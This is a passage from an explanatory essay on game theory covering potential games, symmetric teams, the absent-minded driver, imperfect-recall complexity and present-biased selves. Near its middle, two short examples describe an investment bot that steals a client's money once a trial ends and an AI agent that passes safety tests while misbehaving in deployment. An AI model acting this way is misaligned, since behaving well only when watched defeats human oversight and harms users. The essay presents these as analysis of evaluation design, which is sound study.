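If the prisoners received only the potential part, they would still defect, and both would be better off than if they had cooperated. Adding the nonstrategic part makes mutual defection worse for both than cooperation, because each loses 3½ when the other defects. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* shows that in any game with equilibria in which nobody randomises, changing only the nonstrategic part can make those equilibria coincide with the Pareto-efficient profiles without changing anyone's incentives. An observer who sees only the choices the players make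 on their own therefore can't tell whether the equilibrium is good or bad for them.

As the number of players grows, the harmonic part of a game grows relative to the potential part. The payoffs in a two-player game with two options each can vary in eight independent ways, of which four are nonstrategic, three potential and one harmonic. With ten players and two options each, 1,023 are potential and 4,097 harmonic. The harmonic part grows faster because each new player adds a separate set of incentives, while a potential still has only one value per profile. These figures don't show which kinds of game are common in practice, but they suggest that a large group needs some special structure to have an exact potential.

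### Games that nearly have a potential

A small harmonic part may have little effect. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, define the distance δ between two games as the largest difference between what a player gains by changing strategy alone in one game and what that player gains from the same change in the other. Finding the closest potential game is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve well. At a maximum of that game's potential, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so at the same strategies in the original game, no player can gain more than δ by doing so.

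If players take turns and change only when they gain, there is also a finite time after which they visit only profiles in which nobody can gain more than hδ by changing, where h is the number of profiles in the game. If they never settle, they must keep going round some loop. The gains around that loop would sum to zero in the potential game, and the gain at each step differs between the two games by at most δ, so the actual gains sum to at most hδ. Since all of them are positive, none exceeds hδ.

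This bound is often too loose to be useful. In a two-by-two example from the same paper, δ is 2 and h is 4, so the bound is 8. No player can gain more than 8 anywhere in that game, so the theorem rules out nothing, even though play settles at the only equilibrium. Ten players with two options each have 1,024 profiles, so δ must be tiny for the theorem to rule out much.

Games far from any potential game can be much more sensitive to small changes in payoffs. In another of the paper's examples, the gains around a loop are 1, 2, θ and 1, where θ is close to zero. If θ is positive, the players go around the loop forever. If θ is negative, the player whose move would gain θ stays put, and play stops.

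Candogan and colleagues also study players who usually choose a best response but sometimes make mistakes. The more a mistake would lower their payoff, the less often they make it. In a potential game, the long-run share of time spent in each profile is proportional to e^(P/τ), where τ measures the noise. When τ is ½, the stag hunters would both go after the stag about 98% of the time. Noise moves them off the lower peak of P and makes them look more like one agent maximising P, but it doesn't necessarily make them better off. In the boar hunt, by the same formula, both hunters would trap hares 98% of the time, although both would prefer to share the boar. In a near-potential game with little noise, play concentrates on profiles whose potential is within 4δ(h − 1) of the maximum.

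Players can have very little incentive to change their strategies and still be far from any exact equilibrium. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) constructs potential games with 4n + 1 players in which a strategy profile is an equilibrium up to an error proportional to 1/2^(2ⁿ), but some player's probability of choosing an option differs by ½ from its value in any exact equilibrium. For 21 players, 1/2^(2ⁿ) is about one in four billion.

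### Games that unfold over time

In the games so far, a choice affects only the present payoffs. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) studies games that move between states, each with its own table of payoffs. Such a game is a *Markov potential game* if, whenever one player alone changes his plan, a single function changes by exactly as much as that player's expected total reward. A game can have a potential in every state and still not be a Markov potential game.

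In the first example from Leonardos and colleagues, two players are together in one of two rooms. In the first room, one player receives 2 per round and the other receives nothing. In the second room, the payoffs are reversed. Each player presses one of two buttons. If they press the same button they stay, and otherwise they move to the other room. Their choices don't affect the current round's payoffs, so each room trivially has a potential. But in each room one player wants the buttons to match and the other wants them to differ, so they are playing matching pennies over where to go next. The same paper proves that every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. This game has no such equilibrium, so it is not a Markov potential game.

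The failure can also occur when interests aren't directly opposed. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma continues with probability ½ after each round in which both prisoners cooperate, and ends once anyone defects. Two prisoners who always cooperate expect 6 each, while one who defects in the first round gets 5. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, even though it minimizes the potential of a single round. In a single round, a prisoner can ignore the nonstrategic part of his payoff because his choice doesn't affect it. Here his choice helps determine how many rounds there will be, and so how long he benefits from his partner's cooperation. Leonardos and colleagues find the same mechanism in a game whose players have largely common interests. As a result, that game has an ordinal potential but no exact one.

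A game with several states has a potential if every state has one and either the players can't influence which state comes next or they all receive the same reward in every state. The whole game can also have a potential when one of its states doesn't. For example, if two players compete for a fixed sum and each then receives what the other has just won, adjusted for the delay, both get the same fixed total, so they have no conflict overall.

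When the whole game does have a potential, the two descriptions also agree about learning. Suppose each player repeatedly adjusts his plan by a small step in the direction that most increases his own expected reward. Leonardos and colleagues show that the players together then follow exactly the same path as a single learner climbing the potential. Unlike the hunters who switched back and forth, the players can all move at once if their steps are small enough. They come within ε of an equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², though it may not be the equilibrium with the highest potential.

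## A forgetful driver and two identical taxis

When all players receive the same payoff, that payoff is a potential, so the group has a single objective. Economists call such a group a *team*. Like any peak of a potential, a profile with the highest common payoff is a Nash equilibrium, as Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner pointed out in their 1972 book on teams. But a team may be unable to reach that profile if it requires exact copies to act differently. The copies might be two machines with the same software, or one forgetful person at two different moments.

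### Two taxis with one program

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes a game with two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile, and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. Each taxi chooses a destination without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff that both receive in three versions of the game.

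| Auto | Mobile | Different permits | Identical taxis | Large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | home | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| home | work | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| work | home | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| work | work | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first version, Auto has a permit only for the work entrance and Mobile only for the home entrance. Each does better by going where its permit is valid, whatever the other does, so the team gets 2. In the second version, both taxis have both permits. They still get 2 if they split up, but nothing determines which taxi should go where. If they run the same program from the same starting position, both must drive to work with the same probability.

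Let p and q be the probabilities that Auto and Mobile drive to work. In the second version, the expected payoff is

1 + p + q − 2pq = 1.5 − 2(p − ½)(q − ½).

When p and q are equal, the product can't be negative, so the best program has each taxi flip a fair coin. That earns 1.5 on average, while taxis that could agree on their destinations would earn 2. Flipping coins is also a Nash equilibrium, because if Mobile flips a coin, the product is zero and the payoff is 1.5 whatever Auto does.

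Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds in any common-payoff game. If no small symmetric change to a symmetric profile raises the payoff, then no change by a single player raises it either, however large. The general result is less obvious because the coin flips are best only among profiles in which both taxis do the same, and a taxi that changes its behaviour alone leaves that set.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could help the team by switching to some action. Let every interchangeable player switch to that action with a small probability ε. The team gains if exactly one of them switches, which happens with probability roughly proportional to ε. It may lose heavily if several switch, but the probability of that is roughly proportional to ε², so when ε is small enough the expected loss is smaller than the expected gain. The team's expected payoff therefore rises, which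 contradicts the assumption that no small symmetric change raises it.

For example, if each taxi drives to work with probability 0.3, the team earns 1.42. One taxi could raise this to 1.70 by always driving to work, but if both did so, the team would earn only 1. Suppose instead that each taxi overrides its program with probability 0.1 and drives to work. Exactly one does so with probability 0.18, for a gain of 0.28, and both do so with probability 0.01, for a loss of 0.42. On average, the team gains about 0.046.

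The third version of the game shows that the converse of the theorem is false. In this version, each group is so large that it needs both taxis. Flipping coins is still an equilibrium, but it earns 0.5, the lowest payoff of any shared program.

How well a team can do depends on which of its members have to act alike. In another example from the same paper, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each holding food or drink. A group of guests at each corner can reach its own butler and the two neighbouring ones. Each group adds 0 to the total without drink, 1 with drink alone and 2 with both. If all four butlers share a program, the best program has each butler hold food with probability √2 − 1 (about 0.41), and the total averages 6.6. If only butlers at opposite corners have to match, one pair can hold food and the other drink, for a total of 8. The theorem covers both cases.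 It also covers robots of different types if someone has to write a single plan for all of them before knowing each robot's type. Emmons and colleagues compare this situation to the veil of ignorance in John Rawls's political philosophy.

### When both taxis change a little

The taxis can improve on the coin flips only by changing their probabilities together. If Auto's probability of driving to work rises to 0.6 and Mobile's falls to 0.4, the payoff rises to 1.52. Once one taxi becomes more likely to drive to work, the other has a reason to go home, which in turn gives the first a stronger reason to drive to work.

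Emmons and colleagues prove that this instability is typical. Except in degenerate games, where too many choices make no difference to the payoff, a symmetric local optimum withstands small joint changes if and only if nobody randomises. In one of their examples, ten robots get 1 if all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and nothing otherwise. The best shared program is to choose a, and it is stable because the robots can't approach the better asymmetric profile through small improvements.

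Emmons and colleagues tested how often the best shared program randomises, using games from GAMUT, a collection of game generators. They drew 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. Finding the true optimum is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known fast method works in every case, so they took the best of 20 attempts, ten with a numerical optimiser and ten with a simulation of an evolving population. In games with random payoffs, the best solution was randomised, and so unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. It was never randomised in coordination games, where the highest payoffs come from everyone doing the same thing. A single attempt found the best known solution between about 25% and 93% of the time, but ten attempts with either method found it at least 87% of the time.

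They also measured how much the instability could lower the team's payoff. In the unstable games, they changed the payoffs by tiny amounts, chosen to do the most damage, and let all players switch to their best responses at once. The team's payoff fell by 56% to 90% on average. The same thing can happen to the taxis. If each receives a negligible bonus for driving home, driving home becomes the best response to the other's coin flips. Both switch at once, like the two hunters who revised their plans on the same morning, and the payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.

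### The absent-minded driver

The members of a team can also be one person at different times. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. If he leaves the motorway at the first junction, he ends up in a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him. If he leaves at the second, he gets home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The junctions look alike, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

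An *information set* is a group of decision points that the decision-maker cannot tell apart when choosing. The driver's two junctions form a single information set, so he needs one rule for both. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The driver gets 0 if he always exits, 1 if he always continues and 1.25 if he flips a coin. His best plan is to continue with probability ⅔, which earns 4/3. Randomising helps him only because he can meet the same information set twice on one trip. The mathematician John Isbell proved in 1957 that if this can't happen to a decision-maker, they always have a best plan that doesn't involve randomising. Isbell also suggested thinking of a forgetful decision-maker as an organisation whose agents share the same interests and follow simple instructions from headquarters.

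Itzhak Gilboa took that reading literally. As Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, report, he replaced the driver with two agents, either of whom is equally likely to face the first junction. If the agents continue with probabilities p and q, their expected payoff is

2p + 2q − 3pq = 4/3 − 3(p − ⅔)(q − ⅔).

This is the same formula as the taxis', with different numbers. The driver's best plan is the only symmetric equilibrium, and small joint changes can improve on it. There is also an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. They get 0 if the exiting agent comes first and 4 if the other does. Each order is equally likely, so they average 2. The driver can't use this solution because he would have to know which of the two agents he was.

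### Deciding at the junction

Once the driver is on the road, his plan no longer seems best. Suppose first that he can't randomise, so his best plan is to always continue, which gets him 1. When he comes to a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting is then worth 2 on average, so he wants to abandon his plan. Unlike a person whose preferences change over time, the driver has the same preferences he had in the bar. He hasn't learned anything either, since he knew that he would come to a junction.

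If he can randomise, the conflict depends on what he thinks he is deciding. Under the best plan he meets the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so ⅗ of the junctions he meets are first junctions. Suppose he uses this as his belief and considers changing only what he does now, while following the plan at any other junction. His two options are worth

exit: ⅗ × 0 + ⅖ × 4 = 1.6,

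continue: ⅗ × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + ⅖ × 1 = 1.6.

Both are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. A plan that passes this test is a *multiselves equilibrium*, meaning that each self does what is best given what the others do. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal plan is one.

The driver expects 1.6 at a junction but only 4/3 in the bar, because 1.6 is an average over junctions and 4/3 is an average over trips. Trips that avoid the dangerous area reach the second junction, so they count twice in the average over junctions and raise it. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed that the driver would therefore think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip beforehand but would refuse it at the first junction.

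Now suppose that the driver chooses a new probability p for both junctions at once but keeps the belief of ⅗. He then maximises

⅗(4p − 3p²) + ⅖(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = ⅓. He expects 1.8 from this change, but a driver who always continues with probability ⅓ earns only 1. The mistake is easy to find in the formula. The first bracket is already the full expected payoff of using p at both junctions. The second bracket counts the second junction again, and its weight assumes that the driver gets there as often as he did under the old plan. If he continued with probability ⅓, he would get there less often, and first junctions would make up ¾ of those he meets.

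He could repeatedly correct his belief and re-optimise. The only plan that this revision leaves unchanged is to continue with probability 4/9, which earns about 1.19. A driver who thinks he controls both junctions therefore ends up worse off than one who takes his other self's behaviour as given.

Aumann, Hart and Perry conclude in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning stage and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. They argue that the driver can determine his action only at the junction where he is. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), which applies their approach to negotiations, adds that this is because an absent-minded player who deviates will have forgotten the deviation by the next decision, so he can't carry it forward.

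In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should believe that his change of mind is a one-off when he may soon face an identical situation. They think the problem's description doesn't settle what he controls, so this has to be assumed. That seems right as a point about modelling, but it doesn't justify the calculation that leads to ⅓. If changing his mind now changes his behaviour at both junctions, he should maximise 4p − 3p², and the answer is ⅔ again.

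### Changing once or changing every time

The two views of what the driver controls lead to two kinds of multiselves equilibrium. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) names them after two theories of rational choice. In a *causal* equilibrium, no self can gain by changing its action at a single visit to its information set, where the change is assumed not to affect what the decision-maker does at other visits. In an *evidential* equilibrium, no self can gain by changing its action at every visit, where what the decision-maker does now is treated as evidence of what he does whenever he is in the same position. Both definitions hold behaviour at other information sets fixed. They can differ only if the decision-maker can reach the same information set more than once.

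Each kind of equilibrium requires a different way of forming beliefs. For the causal kind, the driver counts visits, which is how he got a probability of ⅗. For the evidential kind, he weights whole trips by their probability under the new choice, so he avoids the error of revising his plan while keeping his old belief.

A person whose beliefs don't count visits can lose money when each decision stands alone. Suppose a coin toss sends a traveller down a road with one junction or a road with two, and he can't tell the junctions apart. If he gives each road a probability of ½ whenever he reaches a junction, he will accept a bet that pays 1.10 on the short road and loses 1 on the long one. Someone who offers him this bet at every junction will pay him 1.10 half the time and take 2 from him the other half. A traveller who counts visits gives the short road a probability of ⅓ and refuses the bet.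 Piccione and Rubinstein use this example to compare the two ways of forming beliefs, but don't decide which is right.

For the absent-minded driver, continuing with probability ⅔ is the only equilibrium of either kind. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the two kinds differ. The driver earns 6 if he continues twice and then exits, and nothing otherwise, so his expected payoff is 6c²(1 − c), where c is the probability of continuing. Always exiting, which earns nothing, is a causal equilibrium because continuing at one junction doesn't help if he exits at the next. But it is not an evidential equilibrium, because continuing with probability ⅔ at every junction would earn him about 0.89.

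Both kinds of equilibrium can be described using the whole person's expected payoff at the start. The evidential equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of a game in which all players share this payoff, with one player for each information set who chooses a probability for every action. The causal equilibria are the points at which no slight shift of probability within an information set raises this payoff to first order. The single objective is therefore the person's original one, and it doesn't have to be constructed from the selves' incentives, as it did for the owners of the springs.

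The selves can still do far worse than the best plan. Suppose someone chooses left or right, forgets the choice and then has to choose again. Choosing right twice is worth 2, choosing left twice is worth 1 and a mismatch is worth 0. Choosing left twice is an equilibrium of both kinds, because either self would cause a mismatch by switching alone. It would still be an equilibrium if choosing right twice were worth a million. The hunters had the same problem, but here one person makes both choices. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that a multiselves equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

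### How hard it is to find a good plan

The driver's expected payoff, 4p − 3p², is a polynomial in his probability of continuing. Every forgetful decision-maker with finitely many choices has a payoff of this kind, and Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that one can also turn any polynomial in such probabilities into a forgetful decision problem. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial over the same probabilities. This is NP-hard, even if the plan may fall short of the best by a tenth of the range of possible payoffs.

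Equilibria are easier to find because local search is enough. The table gives the results that Tewolde and colleagues collected and extended in 2024. These results apply to solutions of very high precision.

| Solution | One forgetful player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, or Nash equilibrium | NP-complete | may not exist; Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide |
| Evidential equilibrium | PLS-complete | may not exist; Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide |
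| Causal equilibrium | CLS-complete | always exists; PPAD-complete to find |

A "complete" problem is as hard as any problem in its class. PLS contains problems that one can solve by repeated small improvements among finitely many options, and CLS contains similar problems on a continuous scale. In both, the search must end but may take extremely long. The PLS result assumes a fixed limit on the number of actions at each information set. PPAD contains the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᴾ is harder than NP, because solving its problems means deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply. There is a fast method for finding a causal equilibrium of one forgetful player to moderate precision.

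In practice, local search often does better than these results guarantee. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built 61 test problems, some with millions of decision points. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan finished on only 17. Local methods, which climb towards a causal equilibrium, were far faster, and in the main results they reached the best plan in every problem where the solver had identified it. But in one larger problem the solver had already found a plan worth 0.69 when the best local method had reached 0.65. The paper also constructs a problem in which all the local methods end up arbitrarily far below the optimum. The random test problems provide little evidence about how often that would happen to real organisations or people.

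### A penalty kicker who forgets

An opponent makes forgetting more damaging. Tewolde and colleagues describe a footballer who chooses left or right before the referee's whistle and again just before kicking, when she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. Say a goal is worth 1 to her and anything else 0, and the goalkeeper wants the opposite.

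If the goalkeeper favours one side, the kicker should choose the other side both times, but then the goalkeeper should dive there. So in an equilibrium the goalkeeper would have to dive each way half the time. The kicker's best responses are then to choose left both times or right both times, which scores with probability ½. But if she does either for certain, the goalkeeper will stop every shot. If she instead flips a coin at each decision, her choices match only half the time and she scores with probability ¼, so this isn't a best response. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, even though both players may randomise.

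The game does have an equilibrium if we count the kicker's two selves as separate players. When both selves and the goalkeeper each flip a coin, none of the three can gain by changing alone. Nicolas Lambert and colleagues proved in 2019 that a causal equilibrium of this kind always exists. But the kicker as a whole is not in equilibrium with the goalkeeper, because she would rather change both choices together.

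The kicker can guarantee at most a ¼ chance of scoring, which she gets by flipping two coins. The goalkeeper can hold her chance to ½ but no lower. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a two-player game of pure conflict has an equilibrium exactly when these two guarantees are equal, so this game has none.

The kicker could close the gap by tossing one coin before the game and using the result for both choices. She would then score half the time, and neither side could do better. But she would have to remember the toss. The same solution is more natural for a team of two people, because they can agree on a random plan in advance even if they can't communicate later. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, treat teams and forgetful players as mathematically equivalent in this respect. They convert games between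 two such teams into equivalent games between two players who forget nothing, provided everyone always knows how many moves have been made. The converted game can be exponentially larger.

### What memory restores

A decision-maker has *perfect recall* if he always remembers which information sets he has visited and what he did there. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that it then makes no difference whether he randomises once at the start or separately at each decision. The kicker's problem therefore does not arise, and Nash's theorem again guarantees an equilibrium.

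Perfect recall also brings the selves and the whole person back into agreement. Suppose the person who chooses left or right twice remembers her first choice. If she has chosen right, her second self will choose right too and get 2, so her first self has no reason to choose left. It still matters what a self would do at a decision the plan never reaches. If the second self would foolishly choose left after a right, the first self is better off choosing left. Piccione and Rubinstein explain that if every self must choose well whenever it might have to act, given reasonable beliefs, the equilibria among the selves lead to exactly the same results as the best plans. A person with perfect recall can therefore check a plan one decision at a time.

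In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measure the value of memory by dividing the payoff with perfect recall by the payoff without it. The absent-minded driver would get home every time if he could remember the first junction, so his ratio is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3. In other problems the ratio can be arbitrarily large. For a single player who follows the best plan, the whole loss comes from absent-mindedness and chance events. Someone who chooses left or right twice faces neither, and she can get 2 without any memory by planning to go right both times. In her case memory only removes the bad equilibrium. But someone who sees a coin land, forgets the result and then has to name it will be right only half the time, whatever her plan.

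Memory can also make everyone worse off when other people are involved. Berker and colleagues describe Alice, who is deciding whether to let an investment bot called Bobble manage her money after a free trial. If Bobble can't tell whether it is still in the trial, cheating is likely to expose it before it has any money to take, so it does better by being honest throughout. Alice can then trust it, and both profit. If Bobble can remember whether the trial is over, it will behave well during the trial and then steal her money. Alice expects this and turns it down, so neither gains anything.

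The same reasoning applies to safety tests of AI agents, which provide some of the test problems in the 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues. Suppose an agent faces one test before deployment and gets nothing if it misbehaves in the test. In deployment it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. If it can't tell the two situations apart and behaves well with probability g, its expected payoff is 10g − 9g², so it faces the driver's problem with 10 in place of 4. Its best plan is to behave well with probability 5/9, which gives it about 2.8 on average. If it could remember the test, it would pass every time, misbehave in deployment and get 10.

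## A person whose preferences change over time

A person who remembers everything can still have selves that disagree, unlike the absent-minded driver, whose selves all want the same thing and run into trouble only because he forgets. Suppose someone must do either seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. As O'Donoghue and Rabin observe in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), almost anyone asked on 1 February would choose the seven hours, but when 1 April comes, most people are inclined to put the work off. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this problem in 1956, in which a plan that is best today may not be best tomorrow, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

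The problem doesn't arise if people discount exponentially, so that each day of delay multiplies a payoff by the same factor δ. The two weeks between the dates then count for as much in February as in April. In 1968 Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed a small change, which David Laibson later took up. If u is the payoff on each date, a person at date t maximises

uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …),

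where β is less than 1. This *present-biased discounting* scales down all later payoffs by the same extra factor. Let β be ½ and, for simplicity, let δ be 1. In February the two jobs feel like 3½ and 4 hours, so the shorter one is better. On 1 April the seven hours feel like seven and the eight hours still feel like four.

Economists usually model such a person as a series of players, each of whom controls only what the person does on one date. A *sophisticated* person knows what her later selves will want, while a *naive* person believes they will want what she wants now.

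### Four films and one coupon

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, someone has a coupon for one film and can use it on any of four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, and β is again ½. The table shows how much each self values the films still to come.

| Self | First film | Second film | Third film | Fourth film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first Saturday | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
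| second Saturday | – | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| third Saturday | – | – | 8 | 6.5 |
| fourth Saturday | – | – | – | 13 |

A sophisticated person reasons backwards. On the third Saturday she would go, because 8 now is more than 6.5 later. On the second she would therefore be choosing between 5 now and 4 later, so she would go then. On the first she is therefore choosing between 3 now and 2.5 later, so she uses the coupon on the worst film. All her selves would have been better off if she had waited for the last film. A naive person waits twice because he expects to see the last film, then gives in on the third Saturday and gets 8. She gets 5 less than he does because she foresaw that she would give in.

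Even a slight bias can do this much damage. Suppose there are 52 Saturdays, each film is 10% better than the one before, and β is 0.9. On any Saturday, a person then values next week's film at 99% of that day's. The sophisticated person goes on the first Saturday and sees a film worth 1, although the last film is worth about 129. The naive person waits until the second-to-last Saturday and sees a film worth about 117.

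Foresight helps when the unpleasant part comes first. Suppose she must miss one of the four films to write a report. The naive person keeps postponing the report and misses the best film. The sophisticated person writes it on the second Saturday, because she knows her third self would put it off until the last. On that second Saturday, missing the second film is a loss of 5, while missing the last feels like a loss of 6.5.

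### Why no ranking of dates explains her choices

Now suppose that the cinema closes on some Saturdays. The sophisticated person with the coupon chooses as follows.

| Saturdays when the cinema is open | Saturday she chooses |
|---|---|
| first, second, third, fourth | first |
| first, third, fourth | third |
| first, second, fourth | fourth |
| first, fourth | fourth |

With only the first and last Saturdays available, her first self compares 3 with 6.5 and waits, because no self in between can use the coupon. No single ranking of dates can explain both rows, since the first Saturday would have to rank above the last in the top row and below it in the bottom row. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that a person with consistent preferences never changes her choice when she loses an option she wasn't going to take, even if she discounts some periods more than others. They prove that for any β below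 1, some set of payoffs leads both sophisticated and naive people to break this rule.

A sophisticated person may even choose an option that brings her only harm. Suppose she must do something once, on one of three days. Acting on the first day brings no pleasure and a later harm of 1, acting on the second brings a pleasure of 5 and a later harm of 8, and acting on the third brings a pleasure of 1 and no later harm. If β is ½, her second self would act rather than wait, since acting is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to her and waiting is worth only ½. Her first self values that outcome at −1.5. She therefore acts on the first day, which she values at −0.5, to prevent her second self from acting.

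A potential that depended on who was awake could do for the two cousins what no ranking of outcomes could. The four film-going selves don't have even an ordinal potential. Suppose the third self will use the coupon if it is still there, the first plans to go, and the second would wait. The first gains 1 by waiting for the third film (4 instead of 3). The second then gains 1 by going (5 instead of 4), and the first gains ½ by going after all (3 instead of 2.5). The second can now return to her original plan without gain or loss, because the first has used the coupon. An ordinal potential would have to rise with each of the three gains, stay level at the last change, and return to its starting value, which is impossible.

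One can always construct a single objective once the equilibrium is known. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, treat a person as one player for each moment. A choice that lasts only a moment has no effect, so they let each self control a short interval and measure its gain per unit of time as the interval shrinks. They prove that each problem of this kind has an equivalent standard problem, in which a single person with consistent preferences would behave the same way. But one needs to know the selves' equilibrium to write down that person's objective, so it has the same defect as the function F that was 1 at every equilibrium and 0 elsewhere.

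The equilibrium may not be optimal for any of the person's selves before the final moment. *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?* (2023) constructs a problem in continuous time where this happens. There may also be many equilibria. Krusell and Smith found a continuum of them when they added present bias to a standard model of economic growth, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts.

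### A patient self who pays for self-control

In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) instead divide the person into one patient self, who lasts as long as the person does, and a new short-run self in each period, who cares only about that period. The two kinds of self get the same utility from a given period and differ only in how much they care about later ones. In each period, the patient self first chooses a level of self-control, r, which changes what the short-run self wants. The short-run self then chooses the action, a. The patient self can't commit to future levels of self-control.

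Write u(y, r, a) for the utility of a period, where y stands for circumstances such as wealth, r for self-control and a for the action taken. Fudenberg and Levine assume that self-control always lowers utility, so u(y, r, a) is less than u(y, 0, a) unless r is 0. They also assume that for every action, some r makes it the short-run self's best choice. Utility varies continuously, and when the short-run self is indifferent, the patient self can determine its choice with a negligible loss of utility. A further condition keeps total utility from growing without bound.

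Let C(y, a) be the smallest loss of utility that gets the short-run self to choose a. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the equilibria of this game lead to the same behaviour as one person who maximises the expected value of

Σ δᵗ⁻¹ [u(yₜ, 0, aₜ) − C(yₜ, aₜ)].

The equivalence holds in both directions, provided that each short-run self does what is best for it whatever has happened before. This is because each short-run self acts once and cares only about the present, so its response to a given r doesn't depend on what it expects others to do later. The patient self can therefore work out which r produces each action with the smallest loss of utility, C, and choosing r amounts to choosing an action and accepting that loss. She also discounts exponentially, so the passage of time alone doesn't make her want to change her plans. The film-goer's selves, by contrast, all care about what later selves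 will do, and none of them controls the rest.

In the simplest version, the cost is proportional to the pleasure the short-run self gives up:

C(y, a) = γ [max u(y, 0, a′) − u(y, 0, a)],

where the maximum is over all available actions a′. Applied to the films, this means that passing up a film worth 5 costs 5γ. Let γ be 1 and let the patient self not discount. The first film is worth 3. The second is worth 5 − 3 = 2, the third 8 − (3 + 5) = 0, and the fourth 13 − (3 + 5 + 8) = −3, so the person goes on the first Saturday. If only the first and last films are showing, the last is worth 13 − 3 = 10, and she waits.

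She makes the same choice as the four present-biased selves whichever Saturdays the cinema is open. A ranking of dates alone could not produce these choices, but her objective also counts the temptations she has to resist. She would rather see the last film after resisting one earlier film than after resisting three.

The two models predict different choices for other films. Suppose there are three, worth 4, 5 and 12. For the present-biased selves, the last film is worth 6 until it arrives, so both earlier selves wait. The dual-self model, unlike the present-bias model, subtracts something each time the person resists a temptation. Here the total is 9, so waiting for the last film is worth only 12 − 9 = 3, and the person goes on the first Saturday. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that random changes in how heavily a person discounts the future can also produce reversals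 of choice. A reversal is therefore evidence against one fixed ranking, but it isn't enough to determine what kind of selves a person has, if any.

Fudenberg and Levine apply their model to saving. If utility is the logarithm of spending, the person saves a fraction δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ)) of her wealth in each period. With δ at 0.9, she saves 90% when self-control takes no effort (γ = 0) and about 82% when γ is 1. If her money is in a bank where there is nothing to buy, she can withdraw only what she means to spend. Her short-run self then spends all the cash, and she still saves the full 90% without any self-control.

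### Whose goal is it?

The dual-self objective can reasonably be called a goal because it stays the same when the films or the person's wealth change, and one can write it down without first solving for an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine say that one can equally well read their model as a single self whose behaviour comes from two interacting subsystems. They also relate their formula to 2001 work by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, which derives a similar cost of temptation from axioms about one person who may prefer to have fewer options, without mentioning a second self.

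But only the first term of the formula is the utility that both selves share. The second measures how hard it is to make the short-run self comply, and it would vanish if that self became patient. Similarly, a factory owner who has to pay overtime maximises revenue minus a cost that depends on his workers as well as on him. The dual-self objective is best understood as the patient self's goal, minus the utility lost in getting the other selves to serve it. It summarises the conflict from the point of view of the patient self, which moves first.

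Moving first matters in other models of divided minds too. *From Rationality to Irrationality* (Gosselin, Lotz and Wambst, 2015) describes a student who becomes sleepy or hungry whenever he sits down to study, although he is rested and fed. The paper models his conscious mind, his unconscious and his body as three players. The unconscious can anticipate how the other two will respond, and the resulting equilibrium is best for the unconscious but not for the conscious mind or the body.

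Under the dual-self objective, adding an option that the person rejects can also change her choice among the others, which can't happen with an ordinary utility function. Experiments have found that people resist temptation less well when their minds are busy, which led Fudenberg and Levine to consider costs that rise more than proportionally with the temptation. Suppose that salad gives 0 now and 1.5 later, a biscuit gives 1 now and nothing later, and the cost of self-control is a quarter of the square of the pleasure forgone. Salad is then worth 1.25 and the biscuit 1, so the person eats salad. Now add a cake that gives 3 now and does 10 of harm later. She still rejects the cake, but the cost of resisting it lowers salad to −0.75 and the biscuit to 0, so she eats the biscuit. With a proportional cost, the cake would have lowered both by the same amount and she would still have eaten salad.

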